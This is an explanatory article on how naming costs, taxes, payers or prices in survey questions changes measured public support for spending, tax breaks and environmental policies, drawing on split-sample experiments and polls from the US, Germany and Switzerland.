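# Cost-free and trade-off questions in surveys on public policy

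## What a cost-free question leaves out

A cost-free survey question, such as "Should the government spend more on schools?", asks about a policy without naming what it would cost or replace. A trade-off question names a cost, which may be a tax, a price, a side effect or something given up. Support for a policy is usually lower when the question names a cost. The drop ranges from almost nothing to very large, and researchers disagree about what causes it.

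The best-known cost-free questions in the United States come from the General Social Survey, which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducts with a random sample of adults. Since 1973, interviewers have told respondents that the country faces many problems, "none of which can be solved easily or inexpensively", then named the problems one at a time and asked whether "we" are spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) lists 23 such items for 2018, including health, highways, space exploration and foreign aid.

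The introduction mentions that solutions cost money, but no item gives a price or specifies whose taxes would rise or which other programme would shrink. A respondent can say "too little" to every item, with no limit on the total. Each answer also depends on how much the country spends now, which the interviewer never states, and it does not reveal whether the respondent wants one per cent more or twice as much.

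Most people want more spending on education and health. In 2018, 77.2% said the country spent too little on education and 5.4% said too much. Smith and Son subtract the second figure from the first to get a net score, which was +71.8 for education and +64.5 for health. (A policy's net support is likewise the share in favour minus the share opposed, in percentage points.) More people said "too much" than "too little" for only four of the 23 items: space exploration, assistance to big cities, welfare and foreign aid, which had by far the lowest score, -36.2. In the same year, 53.2% said their own federal income tax was too high and 2.5% said it was too low.

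Answers reverse when surveys ask about total spending instead of individual programmes. AP-NORC's *Many dissatisfied with the government's spending priorities* (2023) reports a poll of 1,081 adults in which 60% said the US government spent too much overall and 16% said too little. Yet in the same poll, 65% thought it spent too little on education, 63% on health care and 62% on Social Security, the federal pension programme, according to The Fiscal Times' *Cut Government Spending or Increase It?* (2023). The pattern persisted in 2025. In January, 62.6% of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Nearly two-thirds say the government spends too much* thought total federal spending was too high, and in June, majorities in AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs* (2025) still thought Medicare, Social Security and education got too little.

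### What a question can add

Trade-off questions differ a good deal among themselves, because a question about school spending can bring in the cost in several ways.

The mildest way to mention cost in a question is a tax reminder, a sentence telling respondents that more spending might require higher taxes. The International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries, includes one with its spending items, and a post on Econlib reproduces the wording. Because a tax reminder gives no amount, respondents must still guess whether the tax would be trivial or painful.

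A question can mention a cost without stating its size, as some older American polls did. Brubaker, in *How big a budget do the people prefer?*, reprints results in which 90% of Americans were very or somewhat willing to pay higher taxes if all the extra money went to education, and 51% were willing to accept a reduction in education spending if it meant lower taxes for them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 41% of them agreed to move the budget in both directions. Both lists of questions also covered ten other spending categories. Majorities were willing to cut all ten for lower taxes, and to pay more for all of them except welfare. Although these are trade-off questions, the answers don't show how big a budget people want, because someone may picture a small tax increase that buys much better schools when answering one question, and a large tax cut in return for a slight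 reduction in spending when answering the other.

A cost-free question also leaves out who would pay. "Higher taxes", "higher taxes for you" and "higher taxes on top incomes" may raise the same sum, but they take it from different people. Finally, a question can name what the same money or effort could have been used for instead (economists call the value of this alternative the opportunity cost). The General Social Survey does this in an item outside its list of problems, which asks whether the government, if it had to choose, should reduce taxes or spend more on social programmes such as health care and unemployment benefits. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), put the result at about 60 to 40 for more spending. He was answering a claim that support for bigger government mostly disappears once taxes are mentioned, and this item is a fair counterexample. However, it sets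 new spending against a tax cut that people have not yet received, which may be easier to give up than money they already have.

### Comparing two wordings

Researchers measure how mentioning a cost changes people's answers by running a split-sample experiment, a survey in which randomly chosen groups get different wordings. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in income, politics and everything else, so differences in their answers come from the wording or from chance. The effect of chance shrinks as the groups grow. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion near an even split, chance alone would produce a gap of no more than about 4 points in 19 comparisons out of 20.

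The General Social Survey has run such an experiment since 1984, giving a random part of the sample alternative wordings for 11 of its spending items. For six of them, including education and health, the wording made no significant difference, and Smith and Son pool the answers. For others the difference was large. In 2018, 23.6% said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 73.2% said so of "assistance to the poor". The figure was 54.7% for "solving the problems of the big cities" and 21.7% for "assistance to big cities". Smith and Son attribute this gap to the promise of results in the longer phrase.

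None of these wordings mentions a cost, yet their descriptions of the benefit change people's answers, sometimes by more than a tax reminder is likely to. A cost-free question is therefore not a neutral baseline, and an experiment on costs has to describe the policy identically in both versions and change only the cost. However large the sample, such an experiment can't show how many people would change their minds, because each person answers only one version. A fall of 20 points in support could mean that 20 people in 100 would turn against the policy, or that 30 would turn against it while 10 came to support it.

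### Positions and priorities

A person's position is whether they favour or oppose a policy considered alone. Their priority is what they choose when they cannot have everything. Bremer and Bürgisser (2022), in *Do citizens care about government debt?*, argue that asking about one policy at a time measures only positions, because it ignores how much the policy matters to the respondent compared with other policies. In their study, people in four European countries were keen to reduce public debt until the question mentioned the tax rises or spending cuts involved.

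Suppose a parent and a neighbour without children both favour spending more on schools. On some private scale, the parent values the extra spending at 9 points and the neighbour at 3, and each would dislike the necessary tax rise by 8 points. Both truthfully say "yes" to the cost-free question. If the question includes the tax, the parent still says yes but the neighbour says no. The cost-free question shows whether people favour the spending but not how strongly, and the strength of their preferences decides the matter when money is short.

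Commentators regularly treat answers to cost-free questions as if they were answers to trade-off questions. Jain (2026), in *One policy that unites liberals and conservatives*, draws on three American surveys from February to April 2026 in which 62% wanted more spent on education, and 56% of self-described economic conservatives wanted more spent on Social Security. Jain concludes that an agenda of popular welfare spending could serve the left very well. That may be right, but respondents gave these answers without being told of a cost, and in an election campaign opponents point out the taxes needed to pay for the spending.

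### "Something for nothing"

The positions people take on spending, taxes and debt clash when put side by side. Wolfgang Schäuble, a former German finance minister quoted by Bremer and Bürgisser, complained that most people "want more government services, fewer taxes and no debt". As early as 1963, Mueller's *Public Attitudes Toward Fiscal Programs* used sample surveys to study how well people's wishes about taxes and spending fit together.

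The subject became urgent after June 1978, when California voters passed Proposition 13, a steep cut in property taxes. The following year, the political scientist Jack Citrin asked whether people wanted something for nothing, and his 1982 book on the tax revolt, written with David Sears, made the phrase the usual name for the puzzle. Later events seemed to confirm that they did. According to a history in American Heritage, citizens who had backed large spending cuts in polls spent the next decade protesting against the effects, including cuts to schools and fire departments in Massachusetts. But California had a large budget surplus that protected its services at first, so a Californian who in 1978 expected lower taxes and unchanged services was right for a few years. This makes the vote weaker evidence of confused thinking than it seems.

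One explanation of the puzzle is that people are confused about public finance. The economist James Buchanan's chapter on *The Fiscal Illusion* discusses the Italian scholar Amilcare Puviani's idea, developed around 1900, that the institutions through which people pay for government can hide what it costs. An article from the Minneapolis Fed reports that many taxpayers misunderstand the costs of government services. People who underestimate these costs will ask for more services than they would if they knew the full cost.

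The rival explanation does not assume that respondents are mistaken. Public services reach people whether or not they paid for them, so it is rational to want a service and want somebody else to pay for it. The General Social Survey's tax item is consistent with this explanation, since it asks about the respondent's own income tax. A nurse can think, without contradiction, that her tax is too high, that schools need more money and that richer people should provide it. Both explanations predict that support will fall when a question names a tax, so a fall alone does not show which is right.

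In *The "More for Less" Paradox*, Welch (1985) doubted that wanting both more services and lower taxes was as puzzling as it seemed. A random sample of more than 900 people in one Midwestern state, interviewed in early 1983, wanted more spending on a wide variety of services and less taxation. According to the paper's abstract, they saw no contradiction because they thought existing revenue would cover the costs if governments moved money between programmes and charged users fees. Brubaker makes a similar point about early national polls, whose respondents thought governments had ample room to use their money better. Such beliefs can be badly wrong about how much money is available, but they are beliefs about facts, and people who hold them are not asking for something for nothing. Welch's evidence comes from one state more than forty years ago, and its support for this explanation was moderate.

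### A budget of 100

Some arithmetic separates the part of the puzzle that lies in people's heads from the part that lies in the way pollsters add up answers. Take a government that raises 100 in tax, borrows nothing, and spends 30 on schools and 70 on everything else. Whatever it spends must come from tax or from new debt:

schools + other services = tax + new debt

Now suppose that majorities want 10 more for schools, 10 less in tax and no new debt, and that other services stay at 70. Spending would be 40 + 70 = 110 and revenue would be 90, leaving the budget 20 short. Better accounting could not close that gap.

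Any two of the wishes can be met if the third is given up. Spending more on schools without borrowing requires a tax of 110. Spending more on schools while lowering the tax requires borrowing 20. Lowering the tax without borrowing leaves 20 for schools, a third less than today. The only other option is to cut the remaining services by 20, or about 29%. The General Social Survey suggests that this would be unpopular, since more people want to increase spending than cut it on 19 of 23 items when asked about each one separately.

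A single respondent can sincerely hold all three wishes. In each answer, the respondent compares today's budget with an imaginary one that differs in a single line, and it is reasonable to prefer better schools or a smaller tax bill when nothing else changes. But in a balanced budget, changing one line requires changing at least one other.

It is also possible that nobody holds all three. Suppose the voters fall into three groups of equal size, each with a budget that balances:

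| Group | Schools | Other services | Tax | New debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to pay more tax | 40 | 70 | 110 | 0 |
| Willing to borrow | 40 | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Willing to cut schools | 20 | 70 | 90 | 0 |

Two thirds of these voters want 10 more for schools, two thirds want 10 less in tax and two thirds want no new debt. Every voter in the table has chosen a budget that balances, but a newspaper would report that the public wants more spending without paying for it.

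It is hard to tell from published totals how many people hold incompatible wishes. In the 2023 AP-NORC poll, 60% thought the government spent too much overall and 65% thought it spent too little on education. If the same people answered both questions, at least 25% held both views. Even they may have had cuts elsewhere in mind, since two thirds of the public thought the government overspent on foreign aid. The poll did not ask them whether the foreign aid budget is big enough to pay for what they want. To find out whether people's wishes are compatible, pollsters have to offer each respondent only balanced budgets or ask what they would give up.

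## Adding a tax to the question

The standard tax reminder comes from the International Social Survey Programme. Respondents read a list of areas of government spending and say whether they want more or less spending in each, on a scale from "spend much more" to "spend much less". The introduction includes a reminder that "much more" might require a tax increase. The General Social Survey has used almost the same sentence with American respondents.

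In 2008 the political scientist Larry Bartels used answers to this question as his main evidence that governments around the world spend less than their citizens want. Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib that the reminder was biased in favour of spending. It mentions a tax only for "much more", which suggests that people can have "more" for free. It also omits that spending cuts would allow lower taxes, so people considering "less" see a drawback but no benefit. Caplan predicted that a sensible rewording would lower support for spending, and he invited readers to suggest one.

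A respondent who would have said "much more" for hospitals might say only "more" after a reminder about taxes. Pollsters who combine the two answers will still count her as wanting higher spending, so the reminder could change many answers without changing the published majority.

Evidence on the effect of leaving the tax cut out of the question is indirect and mixed. The polls that Brubaker reprints, in which majorities accepted cuts in return for lower taxes, fit Caplan's prediction, but the General Social Survey's choice between lower taxes and social programmes does not. Nor does a New York Times/CBS poll from August 2008, mentioned by one of Caplan's readers, in which 67% thought it more important to provide health coverage for all Americans than to hold down taxes. Another reader, who worked in government budgeting, defended the original wording. He argued that a spending cut would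 not lead to lower taxes for a good while because the government was in deficit. If so, a question that promises lower taxes in return for cuts would be misleading too.

### A randomised test in Germany

Researchers tested how much a tax reminder changes answers by running a split-sample experiment in the German Internet Panel, which surveys a random sample of people aged 16 to 75 online every two months. The panel's staff recruited members face to face and gave equipment and training to those without a computer or internet access. About 42% of the people they approached in the first waves took part. Earlier surveys, including one on education in eight European countries, had found that support fell when questions mentioned taxes, but few had looked at pensions or health care.

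The experiment covered five items, asked in different waves of the panel. Four were about government spending on pensions, health care, long-term care and unemployment benefits, with five possible answers from "spend much less" to "spend much more". For the fifth, respondents rated their agreement that the government should reduce differences in income, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to answer each item either in its cost-free form or with a reminder that what they wanted might require a tax increase.

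Average support was lower with the reminder for all five items, but three of the drops were too small to distinguish from chance. In the table below, each range extends about two standard errors on either side of the drop. The standard error is the drop divided by its published t-statistic.

| Item | Fall in average support (points on a 5-point scale) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 0.03 | rise of 0.03 to fall of 0.09 |
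| Pensions | 0.05 | rise of 0.04 to fall of 0.14 |
| Health care | 0.06 | rise of 0.05 to fall of 0.17 |
| Unemployment benefits | 0.15 | fall of 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Redistribution | 0.27 | fall of 0.19 to 0.35 |

The average would fall by 0.27 if 27 people in 100 moved one step down the scale and nobody else moved, and by 0.05 if only five people moved. These shifts are modest, and an average doesn't show whether any majority changed sides.

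The researchers had predicted this pattern. Nearly everyone expects to grow old or fall ill, and so to benefit from spending on pensions, health care and long-term care. Unemployment benefits and redistribution go to fewer people, and taxpayers who don't expect to be among them have less reason to pay. The evidence for this explanation is stronger for redistribution than for unemployment benefits. The falls for unemployment benefits and health care differ by 0.09, which could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. The fall for redistribution is clearly larger than for pensions, though the redistribution question used a different scale and asked about a goal instead of a budget.

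The researchers also acknowledged a rival explanation, that people may already consider the cost of some programmes. If Germans know that pensions and health care are expensive, a reminder adds little. Under both explanations, a cost-free question about pensions gives much the same result as one with a mild reminder, but a cost-free question about redistribution overstates support.

The results also bear on Caplan's complaint about "more". The researchers described their reminder as applying to anyone who preferred more spending, not just to those who wanted much more. If respondents understood it that way, support for pensions, health care and long-term care held up even when a moderate increase was no longer presented as free. The experiment can't settle his complaint about cuts, because neither version of the questions mentioned lower taxes.

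### Income and ideology

The researchers expected people with high incomes to react most strongly to the reminder, since they would pay most of any new tax. They divided respondents into four groups by personal net income, from under €1,000 a month to over €3,000. The results for pensions, unemployment benefits and redistribution broadly matched this expectation. The poorest group showed no significant change on any of the three, though its support for pension spending rose slightly, by 0.105. Better-off groups more often turned against spending than the poorest group did, and the middle-income group (€1,000 to €2,000) was especially sensitive to the reminder. No income group significantly changed its view of long-term care.

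Health care showed the opposite pattern. Support fell by about 0.22 in both the low-income and middle-income groups, did not change among people with high incomes and rose among those with very high incomes. The researchers considered whether the insurance system could be responsible, because Germans above an income threshold can leave the statutory scheme and insure themselves privately. But they conceded that this should make high earners more opposed to a health tax, since they would pay it without benefiting, and they left the result unexplained. It may be due to chance. Five items and four income groups produce 20 separate estimates, and on average one in 20 will pass the usual test of significance when there is no real effect.

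Left-leaning respondents lowered their support for spending, including on pensions, when reminded of taxes. Right-leaning respondents did not react significantly more strongly, and on pensions and redistribution they seemed, if anything, to react less. The researchers had expected people on the right to react more, because they tend to dislike taxes anyway and a reminder would give them a further reason to oppose spending. The result makes sense if people on the right think about taxes whether or not a survey mentions them.

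As a result, left and right were closer together with the reminder than without it. Some researchers recommend trade-off questions because they think these produce more considered answers, which should follow people's interests and political values more closely. The German answers did not do so consistently. However, the smaller gap between left and right may be no less accurate, since left-leaning people may dislike paying tax more than their answers to cost-free questions suggest.

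### Who pays the tax

The German reminder left open who would pay. Zacher (2024) tested how much that matters in *What Forms of Redistribution Do Americans Want?* by tying specific benefits to specific taxes. The survey reached 1,201 Americans online in late 2022 and early 2023, and deliberately oversampled people with household incomes above $200,000, who made up 382 of the respondents. Respondents rated proposals from 0 to 100. Some proposals included only benefits, such as more money for schools, public pre-kindergarten or renewable energy, and others included only taxes. The rest combined the two, for example a tax rise on households earning over $1 million to fund public schools.

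*Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay* (Dolan, 2025) reports that support for the same benefit differed by 17 to 23 percentage points depending on the tax that came with it. Majorities, sometimes very large ones, backed bundles of a benefit and a tax when only families with incomes above $1 million paid. Support was lukewarm when the tax started at $200,000, and no bundle that raised taxes on all incomes reached 50%. The gap between support for a benefit alone and support for it with a tax on everyone could be even larger, at nearly 30 points for public pre-kindergarten.

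These effects look much bigger than those in Germany, but Zacher's bundles included a definite tax rise, whereas the German reminder raised only the possibility of one. Zacher's respondents also rated benefits, taxes and bundles in a single survey, so some may have noticed that a tax had been added to a programme they had just praised, and rated the bundle lower than if they had seen it alone. The example Dolan gives doesn't state the size of the tax rise, so respondents who pictured a large one had good reason to say no.

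Self-interest explains part of the pattern. Affluent respondents were more sensitive than others to which tax came with a benefit, and their support dropped when the tax would fall on high-income households like theirs. The gap between richer and poorer respondents was large among Republicans and smaller among Democrats, although affluent Democrats were less supportive of bundles that would cost them directly.

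A tax on the rich was sometimes more popular alone than when bundled with a programme. Self-interest does not explain this, because most people would not pay the tax. Some respondents must have disliked the programme itself or doubted that the government would spend the money well.

Polls that ask only about taxes show the same preference for taxing richer people. In a Hoover Institution poll, 60% of respondents wanted families earning over $1 million to pay higher federal income taxes, compared with 41% for families earning over $400,000 and 13% for families earning over $100,000. Between the highest and lowest thresholds, support fell from 83% to 15% among Harris voters and from 46% to 10% among Trump voters. The lowest threshold also includes families earning over $1 million, so those who rejected it were rejecting a tax increase on the additional families.

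Respondents were similarly protective of the middle class in YouGov's *Taxes* (2026), a March survey of 1,098 US adult citizens. It found that 63% thought the wealthy paid too little tax, while 58% thought the middle class paid too much and only 3% thought it paid too little. Forty percent thought they themselves paid more than their fair share.

If people object mainly to paying the tax themselves, then naming a tax that falls on someone else should do little to reduce support for a policy. Navigator Research's *Biden's Economic Plan Earns Majority Support in Republican Battlegrounds* found this pattern. Support held steady or rose slightly when people were told how the plan would be paid for, and higher taxes on the wealthy were widely popular. Navigator is a progressive polling project with an interest in the plan's success, but its result agrees with Zacher's. A trade-off question therefore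 does not always lower support, and a figure for "support after hearing the cost" means little unless the poll also reports who would pay.

### Subsidies through the tax code

Governments can also make a cost hard to see. A government that wants to help a family with its rent can send the family $1,000, or it can take $1,000 off the family's tax bill and pay out the difference if the bill is smaller than that. Both options leave the family with the same money and cost the treasury $1,000. Tax lawyers call the tax version a tax expenditure, a term the scholar Stanley Surrey introduced in the 1960s. Surrey thought the public almost completely overlooked this kind of spending.

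Clarke and Fox (2015), in *Perceptions of Taxing and Spending*, tested whether people treat the two forms as equivalent. They used a Google service that let visitors to a website read paid content in return for answering a survey question. Each person answered one question of at most 175 characters. They asked the main questions in November 2013 and received between 467 and 632 usable answers to each.

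| Proposal | Support as a tax break | Support as a cash payment |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per family towards rent | 34% | 24% |
| $1,000 per disabled person | 40% | 30% |
| Help with mortgage interest | 68% | 26% |
| Help with mortgage interest, costing $100 billion a year | 56% | 20% |

The results for rent and disability are the most reliable, because both versions described a new policy with the same value to each recipient. In those cases, the tax break was about 10 points more popular. The two mortgage versions differed in other ways. American homeowners can already deduct mortgage interest from taxable income, so the cash version asked people to replace an existing arrangement, and many people prefer to leave things as they are. The cash would also have covered the same share of everyone's interest, while the value of the deduction rises with income.

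Confusion about tax credits does not seem to explain the gap. Support for the rent proposal was 34% when Clarke and Fox explained that families owing less than $1,000 would get the rest in cash, and 35% when they only called it a "refundable tax credit". They also asked people which they would rather receive themselves. 43% chose a $1,000 cheque and 20% chose a credit, and the cheque led in all five versions of the question. Many people would apparently rather receive a cheque but prefer their government to give out credits.

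One reason may be that a tax break looks cheaper. Clarke and Fox described a $6 billion programme for blind people as either a tax cut or a payment. Both versions gave the cost, yet 37% thought the payment would add "a lot" to the deficit, while 32% thought the tax cut would. This 5-point difference is about half the gap in support for the other policies, so looking cheaper probably doesn't fully explain that gap.

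The mortgage questions separate the effect of stating a price from the effect of offering a tax deduction rather than a cash payment. Telling people that the deduction cost $100 billion a year reduced support for it by 11 points, even though they were not told who would pay. But the deduction was still 36 points more popular than the cash payment when both had the same stated price. So stating a price lowers support without making people see a tax break as spending.

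Faricy and Ellis (2013), in *Public Attitudes Toward Social Spending in the United States*, found more mixed results among 373 undergraduates at one university. The students rated three programmes, each described at random as either a tax break or a government payment. A retirement savings programme had 54% support as a tax break and 40% as a payment. Support for mortgage interest assistance did not differ significantly between the two descriptions, and food stamps were equally popular in both forms. Faricy and Ellis suggest that food stamps are so familiar that a new description barely affects what people think of them.

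The experiment also varied whether the descriptions said who would gain. Support for the retirement programme fell from 56% to 42% when students learned about its unequal benefits, and support for the mortgage programme fell from 33% to 21% when they read that the largest sums typically went to the owners of the most expensive homes. This information reduced support at least as much as changing the subsidy from a tax break to a payment did. Republicans were more sensitive to the form of the subsidy, and Democrats to information about who gained from it.

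Students are a weak guide to the size of these effects in the population. Few of them have a mortgage or much experience of paying tax, and an average of only 27% across all four versions supported the mortgage programme, far fewer than in Clarke and Fox's sample. Tax breaks are also not always more popular than payments. Clarke and Fox describe an older study in which the economist Steven Sheffrin asked 150 economics students about a $1 million subsidy for firms. The students liked it about equally as a tax break and as a payment. When a further question revealed that the tax break would reduce the firms' tax to zero, they preferred the payment, apparently because they thought companies ought to pay some tax.

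These experiments are a reason for caution about the popularity of tax credits. Yokley (2026), writing for the polling firm Morning Consult, reports that 80% of 1,100 Americans supported a child tax credit, whether Trump or the Democrats proposed it. Monthly payments to parents worth the same amount might well be less popular, perhaps by roughly the 10 points found in Clarke and Fox's experiments, although those tested smaller and less familiar benefits.

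### Programmes and taxes side by side

Pollsters have recently asked about taxes alongside the programmes people want. YouGov (2026) did this in a February poll for The Economist, and the answers on spending followed the same pattern as AP-NORC's. RealClearPolling's *Americans Want Lower Taxes, Higher Government Spending* reports that 43% wanted total spending to fall and 28% wanted it to rise, although majorities or pluralities opposed cuts to most programmes. Personal income tax was the least popular way to raise money, as 53% wanted it lower and 12% wanted it higher. Corporate income tax was the exception, as 49% wanted it raised and 19% wanted it reduced. In the same poll, 60% said that billionaires paid too little tax.

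The same people answered both sets of questions, but nobody had to say which tax should pay for which programme, or whether they would still want a programme if it had to be funded by a tax they disliked.

Other polls state a price but no tax. In February 2026 the Program for Public Consultation asked Americans about spending an extra $13 billion on treatment for substance use disorder, enough for nearly everyone who wanted treatment to get it. According to Voice of the People's *The National Common Ground*, 75% were in favour, including 69% of Republicans. Few respondents are likely to know whether $13 billion is a lot for a government to spend. It comes to roughly $50 for each American adult. Asking people whether they would pay $50 might get a different answer, although the cost is the same.

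A question can also ask about respondents' own taxes. A July 2026 poll by Issues & Insights (2026) and TIPP asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I am willing to pay higher taxes to support more social programs." This wording makes it clearer who pays than a tax reminder does. But the poll had just asked whether the United States was evolving into "a big government socialist state", and 48% had agreed. Respondents had socialism in mind as well as the cost when they reached the tax statement, so their answers can't isolate the effect of the tax.

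Support for a tax can rise as well as fall when a question connects it with spending. In May 2025, YouGov interviewed 1,125 people for the Reagan Foundation's *2025 Reagan National Economic Survey* (2025), which was designed to cover scarcity and trade-offs. One question was about how to preserve Social Security, and a little over 60% preferred raising taxes to reducing benefits for future retirees (Reagan Foundation, *Reagan National Economic Forum Survey 2025*, 2025). People under 30 split almost evenly, 51% to 49%, although they are the future retirees whose benefits would shrink. In every older group, about two thirds chose taxes.

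In the YouGov poll nine months later, only 13% wanted a higher Social Security payroll tax when asked about the tax alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because "raising taxes" lets people imagine that someone richer will pay, while the payroll tax comes out of most workers' wages. Even so, a gap of nearly 50 points suggests that many Americans who reject a tax considered alone would accept one to prevent a cut in a programme they value.

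## Pricing environmental protection and regulation

A government can make people pay for a policy without collecting or spending any money itself. Suppose a new safety rule adds $300 to the price of every new car. Americans buy roughly 15 million new cars a year, so the rule would cost about $4.5 billion annually. Congress would have to vote for a subsidy of that size for safer cars, and it would appear in the federal budget. The cost of the rule would appear only in car prices, where it isn't listed separately.

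Buyers may not bear all of that cost. The carmaker can accept lower profits, pay its workers less or build fewer cars. Other costs of regulation never appear on a bill, such as the harm done when a medicine arrives a year late or a company decides not to build a factory. Even the tax breaks that Clarke and Fox studied are easier to measure, because officials can estimate the lost revenue from tax returns. American agencies publish cost estimates for their largest rules, but few survey respondents are likely to have read them. The benefits are just as hard to see, since nobody knows which asthma attacks cleaner air has prevented. A question that mentions only a rule's costs can mislead as much as one that mentions only its benefits.

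Large majorities support environmental rules when survey questions don't mention costs. AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026) found that 69% of 3,424 adults surveyed in July 2026 supported strict enforcement of clean air and water regulations, and 63% supported incentives for new renewable energy projects. Earlier that year, 77% supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, according to George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026).

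Policies with visible costs get less public support. Many economists recommend a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of emissions, as the cheapest way to cut them. Montfort (2023), in *Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization*, explains that voters tend to prefer subsidies because a carbon price imposes a direct cost that they can see. A Swiss climate bill of 2021 would have added about 55 cents to the price of a litre of heating oil. Two thirds of that revenue would have gone back to citizens in equal shares, as a credit on an insurance bill, where people are less likely to notice it. Voters rejected the bill by 51.6% to 48.4%. The bill also contained many other measures, so the vote doesn't show that the visible charges caused its defeat.

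### From prices to a demand curve

The most direct way to price a policy is to ask people the maximum they would pay for it, which economists call their willingness to pay. But few people have thought about what a cleaner river is worth to them in dollars, and many leave the answer blank or give a round number. People find it easier to say yes or no to a stated price, as shoppers and voters do all the time.

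Someone who says yes to $10 might also have said yes to $200, so one answer gives little information about the most that person would pay. Pollsters therefore run a split-sample experiment in which each group sees a different price. The share saying yes at each price is an estimate of the share of the population that would pay at least that much. These shares form a demand curve when plotted against price.

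In a hypothetical survey, a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they would support a river clean-up that raised their water bill by one of four amounts, with 250 people randomly assigned to each amount.

| Extra cost per month (invented) | Share saying yes (invented) |
|---|---|
| $5 | 70% |
| $10 | 55% |
| $20 | 40% |
| $40 | 20% |

The median willingness to pay is the price at which half the people say yes. Here it lies between $10 and $20, at about $13 if the share saying yes falls in a straight line between those prices.

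The mean takes a little more work. At $5, 30% said no, so count them as paying nothing. Another 15% would accept $5 but not $10 (70 minus 55), 15% would accept $10 but not $20, 20% would accept $20 but not $40, and the last 20% would accept $40. If everyone pays only the highest listed price they would accept, the mean is:

0.15 × $5 + 0.15 × $10 + 0.20 × $20 + 0.20 × $40 = $14.25

This is a cautious estimate, because some of those who accepted $40 would have paid more.

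Now suppose the clean-up would cost every household $14 a month. Its average value is slightly higher than that, so a cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. But most people value it at less than $14, so it would lose a referendum. A poll that reports only one of the two figures can mislead readers about the other. Both figures come from people who didn't have to pay, so they are subject to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay.

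### A monthly climate fee

The longest-running American example comes from AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), which have asked about a climate fee since 2016. In the latest wave, from July 2026, most people were unwilling to pay a monthly carbon fee, but the average American was willing to pay about $29 a month to combat climate change, according to EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate*. Adjusted for inflation, that average was the lowest in the ten years of the series.

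AP-NORC (2025) asked 3,154 adults to suppose Congress was going to impose a carbon fee that would raise their household's monthly spending on energy, including fuel for cars. Each person saw one of six amounts for the increase, assigned at random.

| Monthly cost | Support, 2025 | Oppose, 2025 | Support, 2024 | Support, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 38% | 40% | 45% | 52% |
| $10 | 30% | 42% | 37% | 35% |
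| $20 | 29% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
| $40 | 24% | 48% | 29% | 32% |
| $75 | 18% | 53% | 25% | 27% |
| $100 | 22% | 47% | 25% | 31% |

No amount won a majority in 2025, so the median willingness to pay was below $1. The mean was much higher. The method used for the river gives about $23 a month for 2025, if the two highest prices share one level of support, 20%. About $20 of that comes from the fifth of respondents who would accept even the highest fees. (EPIC may have calculated its $29 for 2026 differently, so the two averages are not comparable.)

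Only about 500 people saw each amount in 2025, so chance alone could explain why support was higher at $100 than at $75. But chance can't explain why support was only 16 points lower at the highest fee than at the lowest, when the highest was a hundred times larger.

Most of the resistance appeared even at a low price, as 40% opposed a fee of $1 a month, or $12 a year. They may have doubted that climate change was a problem, expected the fee to rise later or thought that it would achieve nothing. Montfort's study suggests that the last reason matters a good deal. In data from a conjoint experiment before the Swiss vote, beliefs about what a policy would achieve were among the best predictors of support, well ahead of income or party. The $1 question is useful because it nearly separates opposition to the policy from opposition to its price.

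Another reason for the flat curve is that the question doesn't state how much warming the fee would prevent. Respondents could reasonably assume that a $100 fee would do more for the climate than a $1 fee, in which case they were weighing a higher cost against a larger benefit.

People reacted similarly to hypothetical prices in an ordinary purchase. The 2025 survey asked whether respondents would buy an American electric car or a similar, cheaper one made in China. When the American car cost $500 more, 66% chose it, and 53% did when the price gap was 20 times as large, at $10,000.

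Respondents were much happier for companies to pay. In the same 2025 survey, 56% supported a tax on the carbon that companies emit and 17% opposed it, while 56% supported limits on emissions from power plants and vehicles and 15% opposed them. In 2026, 62% wanted companies to pay a carbon tax. The tax questions did not mention any cost to households, but economists expect companies to pass much of such a tax on to their customers, so it could cost a household far more than $1 a month.

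Support for the $1 fee was 52% in 2021, 38% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 38% in 2025. AP-NORC stressed the fall from 2021 to 2025, but the decline was not steady. Comparisons with the earliest waves are even weaker, because those waves asked only about electricity bills. R&D World reported that 57% accepted $1 in 2016. The Washington Times (2019) reported the same share for 2018, when 28% accepted $10 and 23% accepted $40.

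Offering respondents a list of amounts can produce different results from asking about a single price. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in April how much they would personally pay each year, in taxes and higher costs, to reduce climate change. The most common answer was nothing, at 38%, but about 55% chose $50 or more. In the AP-NORC survey, only 38% backed a fee of $12 a year. That survey covered all adults rather than registered voters, but the form of the question probably matters too. People who see a list running up to $2,500 may feel that $50 is a modest contribution, and the Napolitan question did not ask them to support an act of Congress. The results were closer at higher amounts, with about 24% of the voters choosing $250 or more and 29% of AP-NORC's respondents backing $20 a month, or $240 a year.

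### Higher bills for renewable energy

The climate fee experiment varied only the price, but Stokes and Warshaw (2017) also varied the benefits in *Renewable energy policy design and framing influence public support*. About 2,500 Americans read about a hypothetical bill that would require a minimum share of their state's electricity to come from renewable sources. They rated it on a four-point scale from strong support to strong opposition. The researchers randomised what else each person learned, including the effects on electricity bills, jobs and air pollution. Some people learned nothing about one or more of these effects, which gave the researchers a cost-free version for comparison.

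| Information added | Change in share supporting the bill |
|---|---|
| Bills rise by $2 a month | −6 points |
| Bills rise by $10 a month | −13 points |
| No new jobs | −3 points |
| Large increase in jobs | +7 points |
| Less harmful air pollution | +7 points |

The first $2 of cost reduced support almost as much as the next $8. The climate fee showed a similar pattern, with much of the opposition already present at $1. This suggests that people react to having to pay at all as well as to the amount. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly to the cost. Telling people that the bill would help with climate change made no detectable difference.

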